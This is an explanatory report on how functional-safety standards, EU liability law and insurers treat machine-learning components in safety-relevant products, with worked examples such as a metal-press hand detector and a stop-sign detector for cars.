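# Standards and insurance requirements for machine learning in safety-relevant products

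## Why do learned components trouble safety standards and insurers?

Cars, aircraft, medical devices, robots and industrial machines increasingly contain machine-learning components, parts whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it explicitly. A system with at least one such part is called a learning-enabled system. Standards bodies publish methods for developing and testing products that can hurt people, regulators use those methods to help decide what may be sold, and insurers decide whether to cover the injuries that still happen. Most of the methods date from when safety software followed a written specification, but a learned component has no specification detailed enough for them. Someone therefore has to work out what other evidence its maker should provide and what the remaining risk costs.

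### A car that must find pedestrians

Some cars brake by themselves when their camera software detects a person in the road. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, describes a process for developing such software in which engineers go from safety goals to requirements, to design, to code, and check that each step satisfies the one before it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens to that process when a trained network replaces the code.

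An engineer can trace any line of the code that applies the brakes back to a requirement, and the requirement back to a danger. The pedestrian detector can't be traced as completely. "Identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement, and below it a maker can specify what the training images should contain. But nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the training set used in its place is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues thought partial specifications could still help. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, a simple rule can reject some false detections.

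Testing presents a related problem. A tester of ordinary software can measure how many of the program's statements and branches the tests have run, which shows whether any code remains untested. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images can run all the code and reveal almost nothing about its behavior. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposed an adapted coverage requirement for ISO 26262, with measures such as neuron coverage, roughly the share of the network's units that the tests activate. The maker can report this number, but it is weaker evidence than code coverage is for ordinary software, because a unit that responded properly to one pedestrian may still respond wrongly to the next.

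Learned components can also fail on inputs that nobody tested. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy. The Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's usual night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. When the dummy wore black with reflective strips on its limbs, much as road workers do, neither the Honda nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at all. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did worse in brighter light, shedding 95% of its speed on average under 10 lux of street lighting but only 62% under 20 lux.

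IIHS could not explain the failures, which may have come from the sensors as easily as from a learned component. Still, anyone who assesses such a system from outside is in roughly the same position. They have good results for one outfit and one light level, but no principled way to predict the results for a different outfit or light level.

### Five problems of verification

ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for general and for electrical technology, set out the difficulties in *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which usually goes by its number, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the same text, adopted unchanged. It describes five problems for anyone who has to verify a component trained on data. In the case of the pedestrian detector they look like this:

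1. No specification exists beforehand. Nobody wrote down whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian; the answer is somewhere in the labelled images.
2. Engineers cannot separate one behaviour from another. They add night-time images to cure missed detections at dusk, and the retrained model gets worse at recognising wheelchairs.
3. Test coverage is limited. Ten thousand successful tests on walking adults may activate the whole network and leave a crawling child untried.
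4. The output is hard to predict, even when the algorithm is deterministic. The detector finds a man in one video frame and loses him in the next, though he has barely moved.
5. The world drifts away from the training data. A garage fits a replacement camera with slightly different electronics, and accuracy falls although the model is the same.

TR 5469 describes two approaches. One is to analyse the trained model until humans understand its behaviour, after which ordinary methods would apply. This is described as generally the harder option. The other is to judge the component indirectly, by how its makers chose the data, trained the model and tested it. TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes according to how far existing safety methods can cover them.

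Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this difficulty comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever technique they use. A hand-written detector, for example, would also have to cope with reflective strips. They regard a narrower set of problems as specific to learned components: the labels and coverage of the data set, the opacity of the trained model, and its tendency to change its output sharply after a slight change of input.

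Some demands that look like AI requirements, such as monitoring after sale, would seem to make sense for any automated vehicle. But the two sources of trouble, machine learning and tasks that nobody can specify, tend to occur together, because makers often turn to the first to handle the second.

### What safety engineers mean by safety

In safety engineering, harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the swinging arm of a factory robot. A safety function brings a product to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a particular hazard. For example, a light beam across the entrance to the robot's area can cut its power when somebody walks in. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly. Hazards can also be designed out, for example by using a robot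 too weak to hurt anyone, and the introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) gives primary importance to this approach.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and standards for particular industries build on it. IEC 61508 requires a safety function to be reliable enough for the danger involved. IEC (2022) calls this reliability safety integrity and defines it as the probability that the system performs its function. The standard sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) that limit how often the function may fail dangerously, with SIL 4 the strictest. ISO 26262 has its own scale for cars, from ASIL A up to ASIL D.

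Engineers can estimate how often hardware parts fail at random. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning the same cause produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. The standards therefore control these failures by prescribing how to develop the software.

A learned detector fits badly into either scheme. Salay and colleagues point out that it will normally have some error rate even when nothing has broken and nobody has made a programming mistake. Its makers can estimate that rate from test data, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and the rate on the road may differ. Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. Some, such as testing at boundary values, apply directly, others need adapting, and a few have no counterpart. For example, a rule against using one variable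 name for several purposes is meaningless in a network that has no variable names.

Developers can reduce the problem by limiting a product's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which it is designed to work. A detector for a slow shuttle that drives around one hospital campus in daylight will meet far fewer unexpected situations than a detector for a car that goes anywhere. In the process that TR 5469 describes, developers define this domain as precisely as they can and check early that their data and tests match it.

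The maker can then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shuttle's safety case might list the hazards, then show that the test images cover the campus in its usual weather, that the detector misses very few people, and that a separate sensor stops the vehicle when the detector misses someone. A safety case accommodates a learned component more easily than a list of coding rules does because the maker can offer new kinds of evidence, though someone still has to judge whether that evidence is enough.

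### The ranks of standards documents

Whether a maker has to do any of this depends partly on the kind of document that requires it. The ISO/IEC (2026) procedural rules set out what each kind may contain and what vote it needs. The most important votes are those of participating members, the national standards bodies that take an active part in the committee.

| Document | Content | Vote among participating members | Lifespan |
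|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | Information only | Simple majority | No maximum; first review due within five years |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | May contain requirements; answers an urgent market need | Simple majority | Six years at most |
| Technical specification (TS) | May contain requirements; the subject is still developing | Two-thirds | No maximum; first review due within five years |
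| International standard | May contain requirements | Two-thirds, and no more than a quarter of all national votes against | No maximum; first review due within five years |

TR 5469 is a technical report with no requirements or recommendations, so a maker cannot comply with it, and a brochure that advertises compliance means very little. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, may contain requirements, but its committee must turn it into another kind of document within six years or withdraw it. ISO describes technical specifications as a way to put work into immediate use and collect feedback before a full standard is possible. ISO/IEC is preparing one on AI and functional safety, TS 22440, and closed the comment period on a committee draft of its third part in April 2026. Drafts are not binding, and all four kinds of published document are voluntary until something else makes them binding.

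Harmonised standards belong to a separate European system. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them at the European Commission's request, and makers can use them to show that a product complies with EU law. Their use is also voluntary, according to the Commission's *Harmonised standards*.

### How a voluntary text gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a purchase contract. If a carmaker writes ISO 26262 into its order for cameras, the supplier must comply with it. Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* lists government contracts as one use of standards, along with laws that make a standard mandatory and laws that accept it as one way to comply.

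Type approval, in which an authority examines a product such as a vehicle model before the maker may sell it, can have a similar effect. If the approval rules make a standard mandatory, the maker must follow it. If the rules only accept the standard as evidence, the maker can offer an alternative but has to persuade the examiner that it is as good.

In the EU, the incentive to follow standards comes from a legal presumption. Every product under these laws goes through a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that it meets the requirements. Once the European Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard aims to cover, as the Commission explains for medical devices. A maker who prefers another method has to show conformity without that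 presumption. However, KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a standard with a published reference may not cover every necessary aspect.

A standard is evidence in court and can help either side. The Supreme Court of California's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018) concerned a driver who became quadriplegic after his pickup left a mountain road. He argued that the truck was defective because Toyota sold stability control only as an option. Toyota's witness testified that no competitor included it as standard equipment on pickups. The court held that the jury could consider this testimony when weighing the design's risks against its benefits, but that following industry practice could not settle whether the truck was defective.

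*Kim* was about custom, not formal standards, but the judges discussed an earlier Californian appeal over a slippery hotel bathtub, where compliance with trade-association standards was relevant but not a complete defence. Injured people also use standards. In Advocate's *The devil is in the details*, trial lawyers describe presenting an industry standard as evidence of a design defect.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will change how liability law treats learned components. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If a claimant shows that a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume a defect. Breach of a purely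 voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker may rebut either presumption.

### What an insurer does differently

A standards body can limit itself to describing good practice, but an insurer has to price the risk that remains. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. The price starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If one car in 10,000 causes a €200,000 injury claim each year, the expected loss is €20 per car a year, to which the insurer adds its costs and a margin for error.

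Insurers normally estimate the first of those numbers from past claims. Those claims are a weaker guide to a learned component, because its maker may retrain it and change how it behaves. Thousands of cars may also run the same network. Suppose each of *n* cars has a yearly loss with variance σ², and the losses of any two cars have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss is then σ²/*n* + ρσ²(*n* − 1)/*n*. If accidents are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks as the fleet grows, but a shared blind spot makes ρ positive, and the variance then never falls below ρσ², however many cars the insurer covers.

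The insurer can set conditions for cover, such as test reports, a speed limit or compliance with a standard. If it requires compliance, the policy becomes another contract that makes a voluntary standard binding. The insurer can also refuse to cover the company, or cover it with an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Some liability policies now exclude losses from AI.

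Other policies don't mention AI. A maker whose policy pays for injuries caused by its products may well have cover for a faulty pedestrian detector, because nobody thought to grant or exclude it. This is called silent cover, and it is uncomfortable for both sides, since the insurer never charged for the risk and the maker may learn only after an accident whether it is covered. Affirmative cover expressly insures against losses caused by AI. An exclusion doesn't reduce what the victim can claim, because under the European Union directive no contract can limit a maker's liability to the injured person. A maker without cover must therefore pay the claim itself.

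## Can a machine-learning component perform a safety function under the general standards?

A machine-learning component can in principle perform a safety function, but nobody has yet published general requirements that settle how much evidence is enough. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and offers little help with AI. TR 5469 adds a scheme for deciding when a maker could use AI in a safety function, although a technical report can't permit or forbid anything. The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Its drafts adopt part of the scheme and leave the details to a specification that ISO and IEC are still writing.

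The 2010 edition mentions AI in its list of techniques for software architecture, but the entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", concerns how a system deals with faults, not tasks such as recognising a hand in a camera image. According to the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, this entry is under review for future editions. The same text warns that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

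### How close the AI comes to the safety function

TR 5469 classifies an AI technology in two ways. The usage level describes how the AI relates to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing safety methods can cover the AI. The table below applies the six usage levels to an imaginary metal press that could crush a worker's hand.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
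|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network stops the press when a camera shows a hand inside |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A neural network looks for faults in the brake |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code that decides when to stop the press |
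| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool writes code that reports brake faults |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling program changes how often workers reach into the press |
| D | Stays outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of segregation and control | A neural network on a separate computer inspects finished parts |

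What a maker can do at each level depends on the class:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards can cover it | Existing standards, plus additional requirements suited to the usage level | No sufficient methods known when TR 5469 came out | No |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Possible |

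A maker therefore has no recognised way to use Class III technology where it could affect a safety function, even indirectly. At level D the class does not matter, because ordinary safety methods can show that the barrier around the AI works.

The same boundary applies to learning during operation. At levels A1 to C, engineers have to train the model beforehand and then keep it fixed, because a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour they tested. Elsewhere, TR 5469 only advises very careful consideration before using self-changing systems at levels A to C, but a maker who relied on that passage would be contradicting the table. The maker can still improve the network by retraining it offline, testing it again and releasing a new version.

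The network that stops the press is the hardest case, because a worker can lose a hand if the network fails to detect it. The network is at level A1, and since nobody can interpret its learned parameters, it is Class II at best. The maker would have to use the existing standards where they apply and find additional methods to cover the rest. If no such methods exist, the network is Class III, and TR 5469 offers no support for using it here.

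The network that looks for brake faults is at level A2. It too needs additional requirements if it is Class II, but how much they must achieve depends on the consequences of a missed fault. A missed fault could leave the press unable to stop if the network is the only check on the brake, but may matter little if it is one of five.

The inspection network is at level D only while it stays separate from the safety function. The maker might run it under a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on one computer apart, but technical separation may not be enough. If the network rejects more parts and workers reach into the press more often to clear them, the safety function has to act more often. TR 5469 gives such a change in demand rate as an example of level C. At that level, the network would no longer be allowed to learn during operation.

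### What decides the class

Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. The libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary C++ code, which engineers can review under existing standards, so TR 5469 puts them in Class I. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

Some learned models also qualify for Class I. Suppose a maker fits a straight line to measurements of the press's stopping distance at different speeds. The line has two learned numbers, and an engineer can check both against the physics of the brake. Once engineers have analysed and verified a model's parameters in this way, they can treat the model as Class I. They can't do this for a network with millions of parameters, because few of those parameters correspond to anything they would recognise.

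The line between Class II and Class III is harder to draw. A technology is in Class II if it is possible to identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough, and in Class III if it isn't. The class therefore depends partly on the state of research, and a network could move from Class III to Class II because somebody published a better way of testing it. Two assessors could also put the same press network in different classes, because the definitions contain no numerical test for when the additional methods are enough.

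### Building evidence for a Class II component

For components that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise (this stage includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. The principle's main purpose is to draw attention to the data, because ordinary software standards barely address data as a source of behaviour. It does not replace the usual development process.

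At each stage the maker works through the same steps:

1. Choose the properties that the component should have, such as robustness to small changes in the image.
2. Identify the topics that bear on each property.
3. Find detailed methods that deal with those topics.
4. Derive acceptance criteria from the methods, such as a limit on the model's estimated uncertainty.

The maker then needs an overall argument, for example in a safety case, that meeting these criteria reduces the risk to a level that would be acceptable for any other technology. One test for acceptable risk is that it should be as low as reasonably practicable.

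An annex works through the example of a deep network that processes a car's camera images. It places the network at level A1 and in Class II, and lists seven properties. One is specifiability, a long-standing problem because it is hard to specify what a pedestrian looks like. The annex specifies the data instead: how many images the maker needs, of which objects, in what weather and places, how to divide them between training and testing, and how to label partly hidden objects. In the example, two annotators independently mark the lane boundaries pixel by pixel, and a third re-annotates a random 10% of the data.

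This is useful guidance on what to document, and an assessor could check all of it. But the example sets no minimum number of images and no limit on how often the annotators may disagree, so a maker who copied it would still have to choose and defend those figures. The example images were also all taken in daytime, so they would do little to support a claim that the car is safe at night.

A second example is a warehouse robot that carries materials. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away things are. Conventional software turns the estimates into a 3D view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. Only the distance estimates come from machine learning, and the designers can validate everything else under existing standards. They also isolate the safety functions from the software that plans routes and receives tasks.

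With this design, the maker only has to show that the network measures distance well enough, not that it can determine when a robot should stop. Standards for conventional safety sensors already deal with a similar question, and the annex suggests mapping the network's requirements and performance onto those standards. But it is still hard to know how the network will behave in a warehouse unlike those in its training images.

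### What happens to the existing software rules

Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains the software requirements, including tables of recommended techniques. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of the 2010 edition and interprets each technique for AI. Formally, the annex covers Class I elements, but many of its comments are about trained models.

Most techniques apply as usual, at least to the software around the model. Rules on programming languages and coding style, for example, suit the libraries that run a network, but they are very difficult to apply to the network itself. Formal proof can cover portions of the system but hardly the whole. Other techniques need a new interpretation:

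- A limit on the size of a software module becomes a limit on the number of nodes, connections or layers, because lines of code say little about a network's complexity.
- Probabilistic testing needs a target probability and a systematic description of the test set, which should also look for unintended behaviour.
- Planning for modifications starts during development. The safety plan can include a protocol for changing the model, with the events that would trigger a change and the actions that would follow.

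Annex A also suggests a way around the missing specification. Some standards for devices that detect people break the task into measurable functions, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. A manufacturer can test a learned component against such a requirement without first defining every way a person might look.

Some of the judgements are debatable. Annex A calls stateless design, in which software doesn't carry information from one operation to the next, inappropriate for AI, but a network that processes each image separately is already stateless.

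The larger limitation is that a technique can apply but establish little. A maker could follow every rule for the libraries, the compiler and the interfaces and still not know whether the press network recognises a hand in a dark glove. Annex A is most useful for showing which parts of the component need no new methods, so the maker can concentrate on the model.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

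In February 2025 IEC circulated drafts of a third edition for comment and vote. The draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the general requirements and turns the classes of TR 5469 into "software technology classes". The draft of Part 4 defines these classes.

According to the scope clause of Part 1, the standard applies to Class I software and, together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. The clause doesn't mention Class III software. A note adds only that the concept of safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A maker might therefore claim an SIL for the processor that runs a Class III network, but that would not be evidence that the network works.

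The scope clause leaves out the usage levels. This may make little difference for most components, because the standard already distinguishes software by its role. Part 3 covers software that forms part of a safety-related system or helps to develop one, which corresponds roughly to levels A and B. It doesn't cover a properly separated component at level D. It is unclear whether it covers level C, where AI indirectly affects a safety function without being part of it.

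IEC's draft of Part 3 has the same title but a different scope, which covers software of Classes I, II and III. In the copy of the draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, a note refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 only "for further details". According to the foreword, all requirements on the use of AI are limited to such references to outside guidance.

The two drafts are hard to reconcile. The drafters may have meant that every safety-related program must meet the ordinary software requirements, whatever its class, and that for Class III these are not enough. But the drafts don't explain this. A maker with a Class III network could cite Part 3, and an assessor could answer with Part 1. The assessor would probably have the better case, since makers must use Part 3 together with Part 1. The drafts also disagree about where the definitions are. Part 1 refers to three clauses of Part 4,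 but in the draft of Part 4 one of those clauses defines a way of verifying software tools.

Voting on the final texts of Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, when the project records still listed both as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, published by an industry group that helps revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

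According to the public summary of the final Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the scope still includes a clarification on AI and software technology classes, with references to external guidance. The summary doesn't specify which classes the standard covers. AI was the first technical change listed in the draft of Part 3, but it isn't among the main changes in IEC's summary of the final version. The drafters may have removed the conflict over Class III, but the summaries don't show whether they did.

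The final Part 3 has a separate annex on "data driven systems". The name could mislead, because the annex's headings in the draft are about systems that people configure through parameters and don't mention models trained on data.

The new edition will also not apply to every product automatically. According to BSI's copy, the requirements of a basic safety publication like Part 3 apply in another committee's standard only if that committee refers to them or includes them. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* says the standard is mainly used directly to develop products such as programmable controllers and variable-speed drives, and in niche applications. A press maker may work mainly from a machinery standard, and would then depend on that standard's committee to adopt the classes.

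### A specification that doesn't exist yet

TS 22440 is meant to set requirements, which TR 5469 could not do. According to the original proposal, existing general standards do not deal comprehensively with AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. The project began as a single document, but ISO/IEC's project list shows it registered in parts on 6 May 2024. There are now three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Part 3, the examples, has reached the committee draft stage, and no part is recorded at a later stage.

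According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for AI inside a safety function, AI in a system that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Makers are to use it alongside the applicable functional safety standards. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, and the examples will include details on machine learning. These scopes cover the right subjects but don't specify how much evidence a Class II component will need.

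If IEC publishes its third edition with the draft wording before TS 22440 is ready, some of the requirements for Class II software will not yet exist. The draft of Part 1 requires anyone who claims conformity to demonstrate that they have met all the relevant requirements. On a strict reading, nobody could do so for the press network.

A maker could also argue for a more lenient reading, in which the ordinary requirements of IEC 61508 are enough for conformity and TS 22440 is helpful but optional. The IEC draft doesn't list TS 22440 among its normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of its own requirements, and its foreword describes the outside texts as guidance. However, the scope clause calls the content of TS 22440 "additional requirements", which is hard to reconcile with this reading.

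In practice the maker would probably write a safety case using the methods in TR 5469 and ask an assessor to accept it. That may be a reasonable way to make a safe press, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. If a customer orders a controller "to IEC 61508" and receives one with a learned detector, the customer and the maker may also disagree about whether it meets the order, and both could cite the standard in support.

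Still, it makes sense to keep the AI requirements in a separate document, because ISO and IEC can revise it without reopening the whole of IEC 61508. IEC will have taken more than sixteen years to replace the 2010 edition, and methods for testing neural networks change much faster. The reference to TS 22440 has no date, so a revision could change what Class II software needs while the main standard stays the same. Makers would have more current requirements but less certainty about what a conformity claim means.

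### Is there a usable standard in sight?

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) investigated TR 5469 and gave their verdict in the paper's title, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. They presented the paper at a conference on system reliability and safety in Turin in November 2025.

A fair amount in TR 5469 supports that verdict. It offers no way to use Class III technology in a safety function. For Class II, its table lists an "appropriate set of requirements", but the maker has to assemble that set from a review of the literature and a few examples. The report gives a company many questions to consider but few thresholds for deciding whether its detector is good enough.

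The drafters could reply that TR 5469 was meant to survey the problem, not to be a standard. Both TS 22440 and ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for road vehicles, build on it. The drafters could also defend leaving the Class III column empty. If nobody knows how to make a technology safe enough, a standard that prescribed a method anyway would give makers false confidence.

The reply defends TR 5469 well, but it offers little help to a maker who needs an answer now. Nearly two years after IEC circulated its drafts of the third edition, there is still no published general specification for Class II software, and the scopes of TS 22440 don't show whether it will contain usable acceptance criteria. The title still looks right in December 2026 on the narrow question of whether a maker can certify a learned safety function against settled general requirements.

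A press maker can avoid much of the problem by giving the safety function to a conventional device, such as a light curtain that stops the press whenever a hand crosses the opening, and keeping the camera network as an extra precaution. If the press would be acceptably safe without the network, the network moves from level A1 to level C. Even at level C, the table in TR 5469 has no methods for Class III technology. This seems too strict for a network that can only stop the press more often, but the restriction would be justified for a network that could also override the light curtain.

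## What must a carmaker show about a learned component?

A car has no safeguard as simple as a press's light curtain. It can't brake for every shadow and plastic bag, so it usually has to recognise an object before it can react sensibly. Carmakers therefore find it harder than press makers to keep learned components out of safety functions, and the car industry has written its own guidance on using them.

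Under that guidance, a carmaker has to show where the component's safety requirements came from, why the data and tests suit them, and what happens when the component fails. The carmaker sets the acceptable error rates itself and has to defend them. For vehicles that drive themselves, new UN rules will also require a safety case for the whole vehicle.

### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. It assumes that the function's specification is safe and covers departures from it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate this limitation with potholes. If nobody specified that the car should slow down on bad surfaces, an analysis under ISO 26262 will find no malfunction when the car hits a pothole at full speed.

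ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns functions that work as designed but still perform inadequately. A working camera may miss a pedestrian against low sun, or the designers may have forgotten about potholes. SOTIF needs separate treatment because ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a pedestrian detector.

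ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts both standards to AI. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning. It defines an AI model broadly enough to cover anything that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues note that this includes some older expert systems.

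Which standards apply depends on the component. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls outside ISO 21448, because its task doesn't require interpreting its surroundings, but ISO/PAS 8800 still applies. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case, a learned component that estimates how much charge a battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

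Skoglund and colleagues assign the trained model to ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional software around it to ISO 26262. That software includes a separate runtime monitor, which watches the battery's voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The monitor lets engineers meet some of the safety requirements with software they know how to verify. But unless it catches every dangerous failure of the model, some safety requirements still apply to the model itself. In the battery study, the monitor caught only some of these failures, so the researchers still had to consider others, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value.

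All three standards are voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800 is still a publicly available specification, and its six-year limit runs out in December 2030. ISO's catalogue already lists it as "International Standard to be revised", but that is the general label for this stage, and the entry doesn't specify whether the revision will turn it into a full standard.

### What each phase must produce

ISO/PAS 8800 does contain requirements with the word "shall", but most concern reasoning and records. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for BSI, sets them out by phase. The main ones are:

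| Phase | What the carmaker shall do | What the phase produces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Define the input space, meaning the range of inputs the component must handle; trace each requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or a possible cause of failure; report where the component falls short | Input space definition; AI safety requirements; list of known weaknesses and the inputs that expose them |
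| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology; assign requirements to components; argue that the measures against errors work; examine differences between the development computer and the one in the car | Architecture; development process; the implemented component |
| Data | Plan the data's whole life, from gathering to maintenance; analyse how gaps in the data could break a safety requirement; specify countermeasures | Dataset lifecycle; dataset requirements; evidence from each stage and from the safety analyses |
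| Verification and validation | Test the component alone and after integration; give every test case pass/fail criteria; look for unintended behaviour; confirm the safety requirements in the complete system | Verification report; integrated AI system; validation report |

These records support an assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case. For a sign detector, the team might start with the claim that the car will stop at stop signs, divide it into claims about detection, data and testing, and attach a report to each one. The team has to repeat the phases because a failed test may reveal a missing requirement or a gap in the data.

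ISO's drafters considered it impossible to set detailed requirements that would bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, because AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. They therefore concentrated on principles for building an argument for each project. An assessor has to decide whether the carmaker's reasoning holds, since reaching a particular score isn't enough to conform.

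### A detector for stop signs

Hawkins, who works on safety cases at the University of York, illustrates the process with a network that finds road signs in camera images from a self-driving car for UK roads. The example covers one pass through the lifecycle, but a real project would need many.

The vehicle's designers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Hawkins doesn't give this number. The designers then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. They arrive at three requirements:

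1. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The wording on false alarms could mean either that more than 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false alarms, or that the network may report false signs as long as it is never more than 99% confident in them. The first reading is much stricter and probably the intended one, but a tester would need to know which is meant before setting a pass mark.

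The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the car gets many chances to see each sign. At 50 km/h it takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera that takes 20 frames a second would record about 115 frames in that time. Missing the sign in six of them would hardly matter. However, because the 95% is calculated over frames, a network could also reach it by finding nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the twentieth, perhaps because of graffiti. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results for each sign.

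#### From metres to a test score

Engineers don't usually train an object detector against requirements like these. The network draws a box around each sign in the image, and they measure its accuracy by comparing that box with one drawn by a person:

overlap score = area shared by the two boxes ÷ total area they cover together

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels square and the network draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap score is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if the score exceeds a chosen limit.

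Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the network finds. Average precision is precision averaged over the different levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these results, typically across several kinds of object. Hawkins requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

A network can pass this threshold without meeting the original requirements. For example, a network that never reports a false sign but finds only 92% of the real ones would have an average precision of about 0.92. It would pass, although it misses 8% of the signs and the first requirement allows only 5%. Hawkins recognises that the carmaker must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but doesn't work through the calculation.

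He does describe one check, which is to show that a box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The carmaker needs even more to show the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out counts as an error in the mAP test. Otherwise a network could pass the test while placing signs too far from their true positions.

The network must also keep its mAP of 0.90 in bad conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

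#### German images for British roads

The data came from about 52,000 camera images of German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. Hawkins wrote five data requirements and checked the images against each of them:

| Data requirement | How the example met it |
|---|---|
| Images must represent those from the car's own camera | The original camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
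| All signs must be ones found on UK roads | The team removed irrelevant German signs |
| Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trained its labellers and checked random samples |
| Every sign must have an equal number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Samples must cover every viable combination of conditions | The team added synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

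Some of these answers would satisfy an assessor more easily than others. Removing German signs doesn't add the British signs that German roads lack. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes, but the numbers of each sign remain unequal, and the network can no longer tell those warnings apart. This may be harmless if the car should react to all of them the same way, but the carmaker would have to argue that.

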